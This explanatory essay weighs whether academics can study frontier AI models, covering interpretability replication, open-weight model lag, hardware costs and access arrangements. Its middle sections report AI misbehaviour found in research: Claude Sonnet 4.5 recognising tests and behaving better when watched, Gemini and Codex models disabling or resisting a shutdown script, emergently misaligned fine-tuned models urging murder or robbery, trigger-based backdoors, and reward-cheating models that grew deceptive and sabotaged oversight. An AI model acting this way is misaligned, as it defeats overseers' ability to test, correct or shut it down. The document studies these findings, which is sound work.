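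One of Anthropic's examples came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for another state changed the answer to that state's capital. Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

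Within months, researchers built free software that did the same for small open-weight models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In August 2025, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode and the nonprofit EleutherAI published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, which reported replications and extensions of the work. The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin also appears in Gemma 2 2B, and changing the Texas features changes the answer there too.

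This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on anything specific to Claude or Anthropic's private tools, and anyone with a modest GPU can now look for the method's mistakes. But it isn't independent verification, because Anthropic took part. It also doesn't confirm any particular graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, since a two-billion-parameter model and a much larger one might well compute the same answer in different ways.

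### What a failed check means

Suppose an academic group had found no Texas step in Gemma 2 2B. That could be because the method is unreliable, the group's transcoders are worse than Anthropic's, or Gemma memorised the answer where Claude works it out. Anthropic could reasonably reply that its claim was about Claude. A failed replication on another model therefore lowers confidence in a method much more than in the original finding.

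The scaling-law disputes were easier to settle because OpenAI and DeepMind made general recommendations for language models of many sizes, so anyone could train some models and compare the results. Labs could make their interpretability claims easier to check by stating in advance which other models should show the same result. If a claim is only about one closed model, outsiders need the lab's permission to examine that model, perhaps as part of a formal audit.

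Checks also depend on what labs release. Epoch AI could correct DeepMind's fit only because DeepMind had published a detailed plot of model sizes, compute and losses. Labs now often keep such figures secret for their largest models, so outsiders can't do the same kind of reanalysis. Missing code also makes checking harder. In their study of the compute divide, Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. About 81% of the all-academic teams had released their code, and the researchers estimated that the rate for all-industry teams was some 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

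A Google employee reportedly lost her job after co-writing a critical 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Academics with tenure are safer from that. But they still have little reason to spend a year repeating somebody else's experiment, because journals and hiring committees reward novelty.

A check that overturns a famous result can advance a researcher's career. The Stanford paper that disputed claims of emergent abilities in language models, for example, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2023. A careful replication that confirms a lab's result is much harder to publish, so researchers have less reason to attempt one or write it up. This distorts the public record, because readers often can't tell whether a lab's claim has survived several attempts to refute it or whether nobody has tried.

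## Does this division make academic research irrelevant?

Academics sometimes hear from colleagues in industry that their work doesn't matter, and Raffel says that people, often students, come to him in despair about it. One version of the complaint is that methods developed on small models don't improve large ones. A more serious version, about understanding, has three premises.

- Some behaviours appear only in the most capable models.
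- Those behaviours are the ones that matter most.
- Only labs can study them.

If all of this is true, academics who specialise in theory and small models are studying the wrong objects. To fix this, they would have to join a lab or persuade one to give them access, because choosing better topics wouldn't be enough.

Another worry is that if nobody else studies the most capable models, labs will choose which questions to ask about them and judge their own answers. Many of the people who could check those answers are leaving universities. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers. In this model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than those with average citations who were ten years in.

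### The case for studying capable models

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Neel Nanda's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team's main aim is for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) to go well. It now starts from an intermediate goal that would help with this, which it calls a North Star, and then looks for a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that shows whether the research is getting closer to the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them, the proxy task would be to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour.

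The team prefers capable models because they do things that earlier models didn't, such as recognising tests and cheating to earn rewards during training. Researchers had predicted for years that models would change their behaviour when tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs that models could recognise a test. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, that such work "only became possible very recently". The team also expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, so today's best models are the nearest available substitute for them. It worries that someone who studies a toy model or GPT-2 Small may spend months on a quirk that larger models don't share. It doesn't rule out such projects but wants a better justification for them.

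The team prefers measurable tasks because of its experience. In early 2024 it worked on making sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. The team says it learned far more once it tried to use them for specific tasks.

Google DeepMind addresses this advice to "industry and academia" and says simple methods may suit outsiders especially well because these methods need less compute. But it acknowledges that its own researchers have frontier models, their training data and a lot of compute, and that it mostly left these advantages out of the discussion. An academic who follows the advice still needs a capable model to study.

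### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its tests

In the team's leading example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and often identified them in its responses. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how it would behave if it didn't recognise them.

One of their methods was quite simple. They took two prompts that differed mainly in whether they described a test or a real situation, recorded the model's activations on each, and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a steering vector, a direction in the activations that roughly corresponds to "this is a test". They then suppressed that direction while the model took the alignment tests. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

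Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report that accompanied the model's release, is more cautious. The effect depended heavily on the test, and Anthropic warned that it might not occur in every kind of scenario. Even in the experiments with the largest effect, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. In 1,000 responses that an earlier version of the new model produced without steering, features linked to test awareness only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned.

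The two companies also interpret the result differently. Google DeepMind says the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic says its findings can be explained without strategic deception, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles. The vector might also have mixed test awareness with ethics, in which case suppressing it would make the model behave worse whether or not the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its pairs of prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but couldn't rule it out.

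This is good evidence for part of the charge. No experiment on a small model could have shown whether one company's tests of one closed model had measured what they were supposed to. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, found low rates of deception but couldn't rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was partly responsible. Outsiders could raise this doubt by observing the model's behaviour, but resolving it required changing the model's activations.

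It also illustrates the worry that labs judge themselves. Anthropic trained the model, ran the steering experiments and then concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very likely "one of the most trustworthy systems yet released". It published results that made its own tests look less reliable, and it recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release. But readers can't repeat the experiments, so they have to trust Anthropic's account of them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 identified tests significantly more often than earlier models, although so far this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

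### Test awareness in small models

Small models also contain some information about whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that awareness of tests grows predictably with size. If that were right, academics could measure it in small models and use the results to forecast it for frontier ones.

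*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), a later paper, found no such regularity across 11 models from three families. Probes could detect signs of test awareness, but in two of the families the signal didn't grow steadily with size, and it was sometimes weaker in larger models. It also moved from later layers to earlier ones as model size increased. Models with a strong internal signal didn't necessarily show awareness in their behaviour, and the relationship between the two differed from family to family.

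Test awareness isn't limited to the most capable models, but the small models didn't provide a reliable forecast for large ones. Researchers can also train a small model to show a behaviour it wouldn't otherwise have. Google DeepMind mentions that others have done this with test awareness in open-weight models. Because academics know what they trained into such a model, they can check whether a method finds it. However, the same behaviour may work differently when it arises during a lab's ordinary training.

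### Labs are outsiders too

Researchers outside the labs can also study frontier behaviour, although in most cases only the lab that owns a closed model can study its internals. When Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, its researchers read the model's written reasoning. They found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

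Palisade, another organisation, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind guessed that coding models may treat the script as a puzzle, but it couldn't investigate because those models are closed. This put one of the best-resourced interpretability teams in the world in much the same position as a university group.

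The Gemini investigation also didn't require analyzing activations. Anyone with black-box access can therefore study some questions about capable models, especially if the developer shows the model's written reasoning.

Academics don't always use the access they have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published evaluations of language models, finds that the models in these papers are falling further behind the frontier. A separate review of 11,628 records on language models in medicine also found a widening gap between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication. Slow research and publication, which have little to do with the labs, probably explain part of this lag, since researchers can often test a new model through its public interface soon after its release.

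### Curiosity

David Bau, who runs an interpretability group at Northeastern University, answered Nanda's team at a NeurIPS workshop that December. He divides his group's research into three areas. The first is adversarial and aims to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, like a lie detector. The second, which Bau considers the most important, aims to help people learn from AI systems so that they don't stop thinking for themselves. The third, which he came to the workshop to defend, is basic science about what thinking, belief and meaning are.

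*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability with glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice. The glassmakers already made spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo heard about the spyglass, built his own and improved it from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The Venetian senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest to see, and discovered moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks we are at a similar moment because AI gives us an example of intelligence besides our own, and one that we can take apart.

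Bau disputes the premise that the behaviours of frontier models matter most. If the aim is to find out how a network represents facts or meaning, a model that anyone can inspect may be better to study than a more capable one that only its developer can inspect.

The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and says that some of the field should do it. But the team thinks researchers do too much of it because they enjoy it, though it admits that the balance is hard to judge. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the DeepMind team that he finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. After a reader objected that Galileo had been working on the great scientific questions of his day, Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and edited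 the essay to say more about this.

Bau doesn't dispute the other two premises, and his analogy shows why they matter. Galileo quickly built a better telescope than anyone else had, and the sky was open to everybody. A university group lacks the compute to build its own frontier model, and it can't look inside a closed one. Bau's own questions may also require capable models. If AI is interesting because it is a second example of intelligence, a very weak model is a poor example. Open-weight models help, but curiosity is a reason for academics to want better access as well as a reason to work without it.

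### Usefulness to industry

Raffel objects to the idea that academic research exists to serve companies. When people in industry call it useless, he thinks they often mean that it won't improve a product or make money, which was never his aim. His group worked on ways for scattered communities to train powerful models together, without a large company. A former colleague at Google told him this was a good project for a university because large companies wouldn't do it. Raffel increasingly works on the risks of AI, and he says this work can conflict directly with industry's interests.

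He also defends small-scale methods on practical grounds. Most researchers and practitioners work with fairly small models, so a method that reliably helps them is valuable even if it doesn't help with frontier models. Matching a large model's performance at a lower cost is also valuable. He adds that limited resources can force people to be creative and sometimes lead to methods that do scale, but he doesn't develop that argument there.

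These are strong replies to the complaint that academics don't help build better frontier models. They also challenge the premise about what matters, because most people work with smaller models, so behaviour that appears only in frontier models isn't the only thing worth understanding. But someone can reject usefulness to industry as the standard and still think that frontier models matter most, because they may be the most dangerous or affect the most people. This objection is more pressing given Raffel's interest in the risks of modern AI, some of which depend on what the most capable models can do. He doesn't dispute that academics are mostly shut out of frontier work, which he says they can't afford. His reply therefore leaves open whether academics can study those risks properly without a lab's help.

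### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 discovery is a better test of whether academic research is irrelevant than any of these general arguments. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. They found that fine-tuning a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, and they called this emergent misalignment.

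Evans had left Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI, a safety organisation in Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine, his team had been studying how much models can report about themselves. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o on examples of people making risky choices, like preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. They wanted to know whether a model could tell if it was aligned. They found emergent misalignment by chance, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Before publishing the finding, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the respondents rated the real ones highly surprising.

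The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*. On unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) quotes one such answer, which suggested that a user fed up with her husband have him killed. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a test without it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

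GPT-4o is closed, so the team had to train it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Customers can upload examples and then prompt the altered model, but they never see its parameters. This gives them more than black-box access but much less than white-box access. The team also found the effect in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper.

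People outside the frontier labs discovered an important behaviour in a leading closed model, using a service that a university group could also have used. This is strong evidence against the claim that only labs can study such things, but weaker evidence for specialising in small models. Truthful AI began with large models, and someone who worked only on small ones might never have thought to look. The discovery also supports both sides of the argument about curiosity. Nobody could have designed a proxy task for an unknown behaviour, but the researchers were working with a capable model when they found it by accident.

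### What OpenAI could add

OpenAI studied the phenomenon within months. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that insecure code wasn't the only training data that caused it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and the misbehaviour spread in each case. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

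They then ran several experiments that would have been difficult or impossible for outsiders. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so a flaw in the safety training couldn't be the cause. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, to reward o3-mini for giving bad answers. This had a similar effect, so bad behaviour can spread even when a model has no examples of it to copy.

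Most importantly, OpenAI's researchers could look inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on its activations and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They turned each one up in the original model to see which caused misbehaviour. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better.

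Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the bad characters, because they make wrong answers more likely, and this also brings out the rest of their behaviour. Developers might be able to spot trouble early, because the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on tests of misalignment. Visible misbehaviour appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The damage was also easy to undo. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment.

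Even with its access, OpenAI relied on the outsiders' discovery. Wang and colleagues say their case was relatively easy because someone had already identified the behaviour and written questions that revealed it. They used 44 of those questions. They don't know whether the whole method would work for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had noticed.

### What outsiders did next

Outside researchers soon showed that they could keep studying emergent misalignment without GPT-4o. Turner and colleagues looked for it in open-weight models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and produced 14-billion-parameter models that were misaligned 40% of the time. OpenAI recommended these models to other researchers.

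In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested the persona explanation on four open-weight models. They found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Turning up single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents from an open training dataset for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Their models also had weaker features for safety and for the identity of an AI assistant. OpenAI had found something similar in its follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, where turning certain weakened features back up made misaligned models behave better.

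Other work examines the mechanism in more detail. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that some of the same attention heads mattered in three misaligned versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Replacing the contributions of five heads in each version with those from the original model reduced misbehaviour more than replacing other heads in the same layers did.

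This research shows that academics can investigate the general phenomenon, including its mechanism, in models small enough for them to afford. It doesn't verify OpenAI's claims about the particular features in GPT-4o.

### Where the charge succeeds

The charge of irrelevance is right for questions about what is happening inside a particular closed model, such as whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised its tests, and perhaps why some Codex models resist shutdown. It is also right for many questions about how labs train their models. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, which is more like an accident that might happen in a lab than deliberately training a model on bad advice is. The models didn't become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Outsiders can try similar experiments on open-weight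 models, but they can't find out whether a lab's latest training run had the same effect.

Academics can still study behaviours that they can reproduce in models they can inspect and retrain, as researchers did with emergent misalignment. They can also work on questions that aren't about frontier models, such as why gradient descent works or how to improve the small models that many people use. A critic could still say that this work matters less, but that is a disagreement about priorities and doesn't show that academics cannot contribute.

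Test awareness falls somewhere in between. Academics can develop ways to detect and suppress it in open-weight models, and they can find out which methods fail. But to learn whether a method works on the next frontier model, someone has to try it on that model, and for now usually only employees of the company about to release it can do so. The stronger the case that academic research is irrelevant to a question, the more the public depends on a lab's judgement of its own product, and the more useful it would be to give outsiders access.

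## How much can be learned from open-weight models and public interfaces?

Anyone can download an open-weight model or pay to send prompts to a closed one without asking a lab for special permission. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set out which scientific questions researchers can answer with each kind of model. They treat a closed model as everything between a user's text and the reply, including the language model and any hidden instructions, filters and tools the company has added. They think such a system causes three problems for researchers.

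### Versions, credit and missing information

A model may change while its name stays the same. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the comparison. The original GPT-3 models, whose arithmetic answers the Stanford researchers rescored in the dispute over emergent abilities, are also unavailable.

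Once a model is retired, researchers can't collect new answers from it to check a finding or follow it up. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on a retired model "expires" with it, which is a little strong, because a correct finding about GPT-3 is still correct and other people can reanalyse the model's answers if someone saved them.

The credit-assignment problem is that outsiders can't tell which part of a system produced an answer. If a closed system multiplies two eight-digit numbers correctly, its language model may have done the calculation itself or passed it to a calculator. Hidden instructions are harder to notice. Most companies put undisclosed text before the user's prompt, and small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the output, so two closed systems may behave differently because their developers wrote different instructions.

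Many tests need a model's probabilities, but a closed model returns only text (the information-restriction problem). In one test, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be an unusual choice but would work, while "water" would not. A researcher can check whether a model's predictions reflect this by comparing the probabilities of the two words, even if the model's first choice is something else.

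Suppose "leaves" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "water" 1 in 10,000. With an open-weight model, the researcher can read both numbers after one run. If only the output text is available, the researcher would have to run the prompt about 100,000 times to see "water" ten times. Even that might fail, because many systems discard unlikely words before choosing one.

Asking the model which word makes more sense would be quicker, but it tests something different. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out that a model may use "an entirely different system" for explicit questions about language than for ordinary text. Michaelov and colleagues add that such questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, and so may make closed models look better than they are.

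Labs could solve much of this by keeping old versions available, offering the language model without its additions, and returning probabilities. OpenAI did the last two for the original GPT-3. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that now guarantees stable versions or gives the probability of whichever word a researcher chooses.

### Which research goals each kind of model can serve

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
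|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model behaves | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if the versioning and credit-assignment problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
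| Explaining a model from its internals | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

By this standard, the discovery of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and Palisade's finding that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown are both sound, because each showed that a behaviour exists. A claim that Codex models resist more often than Gemini would be less reliable, since hidden instructions could explain the difference. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models for research on how AI affects people, because those are the systems people use.

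The table leaves out fine-tuning services, such as the one Truthful AI used on GPT-4o. These services let researchers run controlled experiments on a closed model, which support much stronger conclusions about cause than prompting alone.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't usually choose a closed model for its reported performance alone. They argue that saying only closed models have the best capabilities means comparing models, and outsiders generally can't make that comparison reliably with closed models.

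This advice is sensible for someone picking a model from a league table, but less convincing as a reply to someone who wants to study frontier behaviour. A single success by a closed system shows that it can do the task, and researchers can test thoroughly whether any open-weight model can do the same. If none can, the closed system has an ability that they can't study in open weights, whether that ability comes from the language model or from a tool.

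### How far open-weight models trail

The size of the lag depends on what one measures. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests only cyber skills. Newer figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings; Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a general index by the company Artificial Analysis.

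| Date in 2026 | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October | Barry | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | General index | about 3 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag comes from a generous test, which counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model beat it in more than 95% of resampled sets of scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the lag rose to six months.

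AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed, since AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months during most of 2025. AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities.

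The lag also grows between releases. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the model matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The real gap is probably larger than the general indexes suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would increase Epoch AI's figure from four months to nearly eight. But the post warns that some companies hosting open-weight models run degraded versions, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

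### Similar scores and different internals

Two models that each get 80 questions right out of 100 may both be right on as few as 60. Even if they gave identical answers, they could have reached them differently. One model might have memorised that 17 × 24 is 408, while the other calculates it.

An overall score can hide large gaps on specific tasks. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release. But it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well it could exploit 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may explain the difference. A distilled model could learn to give the same answers as the original without learning the same computations.

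Researchers without access to a closed model can wait for an open-weight model of similar capability and study that instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. It was released in September 2025 and scores 147 on the ECI. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released four months later, scores 148. A university group could try the same experiment on Kimi K2.5, but the result wouldn't show why Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests, because the two companies trained their models separately.

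The two models might still have similar representations, as different networks often do, but only someone who could look inside both could check.

### The hardware for a trillion parameters

The largest open-weight models are hard to run. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, according to Raschka's catalogue. The parameters alone need about 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each, or 1 terabyte at 8 bits.

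| Bits per parameter | Memory | Chips with 80 gigabytes each | Eight-chip machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 25 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 13 | 2 |

These are minimums, since the chips also need room for activations. The typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs, which could hold less than a third of the 8-bit version if each had 80 gigabytes of memory. The 16-bit version needs four machines with eight A100s each, which would cost nearly $800,000 at the survey's price of almost $200,000 per machine. Storing the parameters at 8 bits halves the cost but can change the model's behaviour slightly, so a surprising result is worth repeating at 16 bits.

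Computation is less of an obstacle. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 55 billion parameters for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a billion tokens need about 1.1 × 10^20 operations. One A100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in ten days if the model fitted on it. It doesn't fit, because all trillion parameters have to be in memory in case the next token uses them.

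Recording activations also creates a storage problem. Suppose a model has 60 layers and produces 8,000 activations per layer for each token, at two bytes each. That is almost a megabyte per token, so a million tokens fill about a terabyte and a billion fill about a petabyte. Saving one layer for a billion tokens, as a researcher might do to train a sparse autoencoder, still takes 16 terabytes.

Attention patterns can take even more storage, because they record how strongly each token attends to every earlier one. With 64 heads per layer, the patterns for a single prompt of 10,000 tokens take about 384 gigabytes. Researchers can choose to save only a few layers, or process the activations as they appear and then delete them. But if they later have a question about another layer, they have to run the model again.

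Changing the model takes the most memory. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 200 chips. Other methods use less memory by training only a small set of added parameters, but the original model still has to fit in memory.

### Running experiments remotely

Researchers can avoid most of these costs by sharing machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States and eDIF, a similar service in Europe, host widely used open-weight models and let researchers read their internal states for free, according to Michaelov and colleagues.

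Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a large model uses the idea of Texas to answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The researcher uses the nnsight software library to write a short program that runs the question about Dallas, replaces the activations at one layer with those from the same question about Oakland, and records the probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento". The researcher sends the program to the service, which runs it and returns the two probabilities. The activations and the two terabytes of parameters stay on the server.

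Many people can share one copy of a model because each change lasts for only one run. This also makes the service much better suited to experiments on a finished model than to retraining. Researchers also depend on the service to host the model they want. A lab could run a similar service for a closed model, but outsiders would have to negotiate access to it.

Companies also host open-weight models cheaply for people who need only the outputs, and some return probabilities. AISI estimates that one of its long cyber tests, at 100 million tokens, costs $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. But a researcher who uses a host has to trust it to run the original model properly, because the credit-assignment problem returns if the host secretly uses a compressed copy.

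### What open weights leave out

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most frontier models called open source come without their training data or the code and procedures that produced them. Without the data, a researcher often can't tell whether a model solved a problem or was trained on the answer. Fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo avoid this problem, but they are much less capable.

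Developers also rarely release intermediate checkpoints of their largest models. Anthropic's researchers used checkpoints to see when induction heads formed, and outsiders can't do this kind of study without them.

Outsiders also lack the reinforcement-learning environments, meaning the tasks a model practises on and the rules that score its attempts. If an open-weight model cheats on programming tasks, outsiders can study how it cheats, but they can't find the badly designed task that rewarded the cheating, or correct it and repeat the training.

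Deployment records are harder to get for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that runs a closed model can see what users ask and how the model responds, even if it seldom shares this. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can no longer monitor how a model is used once its weights are public. Nobody then has a complete record that academics could request.

Finally, labs don't release every model they train. Epoch AI and Raschka warn that private models may be ahead of the public ones they compared. If a new kind of misbehaviour first appears in a private model, outsiders can't look for it until the lab describes it or another developer's model shows it.

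### How secure is the supply?

Open-weight models permanently solve the versioning problem for researchers who keep a copy, because no company can change that copy or take it away. However, companies don't have to release the weights of their future models.

Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed from April 2026 and later released an open-weight version. *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*, in The Indian Express, attributes the release to competition from Chinese open-weight models. A company that releases weights to win customers may stop when it has won them or when the strategy fails.

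The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and that the developer of GLM has allegedly delayed releases as a result. American labs are also making distillation harder. The article estimates that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could grow to nine months, though this is a guess about the combined effect of several policies.

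Safety is the most serious objection to open weights. A developer can't withdraw a dangerous model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Tse and colleagues think the expense of running the largest models limits misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. The $1,000 figure suggests that this expense is a weak protection, because attackers can use cheap hosting just as academics can.

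Defenders of open weights reply that the same models help people protect themselves. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an article in The Next Web, reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, answers that attackers can adapt within a week but a hospital cannot. Both points may be true, and the balance of benefit and risk probably depends on the ability in question. Deciding whether to release a model's weights is much harder if the model is good at finding software flaws than if it is good at translation.

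Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the developer of GLM, propose that pre-release evaluations should flag dangerous capabilities at a lower level in open-weight models than in closed ones. If developers followed this advice, they would be most likely to withhold the weights of the models with the most dangerous abilities. Safety researchers have especially good reasons to study those models, but would need a company's permission to look inside them.

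## How could academics get access to frontier models?

People who propose ways to give outsiders access to closed models usually have auditors in mind, who check whether a model or a company meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety claims and practices by a third party with secure access to non-public information. Researchers try to explain why a model behaves as it does. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, an auditor would want to know whether the model still behaves acceptably when it doesn't recognise a test, while a researcher would want to know how training taught it to recognise tests.

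An access arrangement that works well for auditors may do little for universities. Auditors can publish a verdict and keep their evidence secret, because readers rely on their competence and independence, as they do when accountants audit a company. Scientists have to publish enough for other people to repeat or dispute the work. They may also want to spend two years on a question that has no bearing on whether a model is safe to release.

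### Research accounts

The cheapest option is to improve the interfaces that labs already sell. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* described an early version of this idea, structured access, as a middle way between publishing a model and withholding it. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) then worked out what researchers would need by examining 66 AI safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers.

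| Who wrote the paper | Own organisation's model | Public interface | Open model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Academia and industry together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Academia | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
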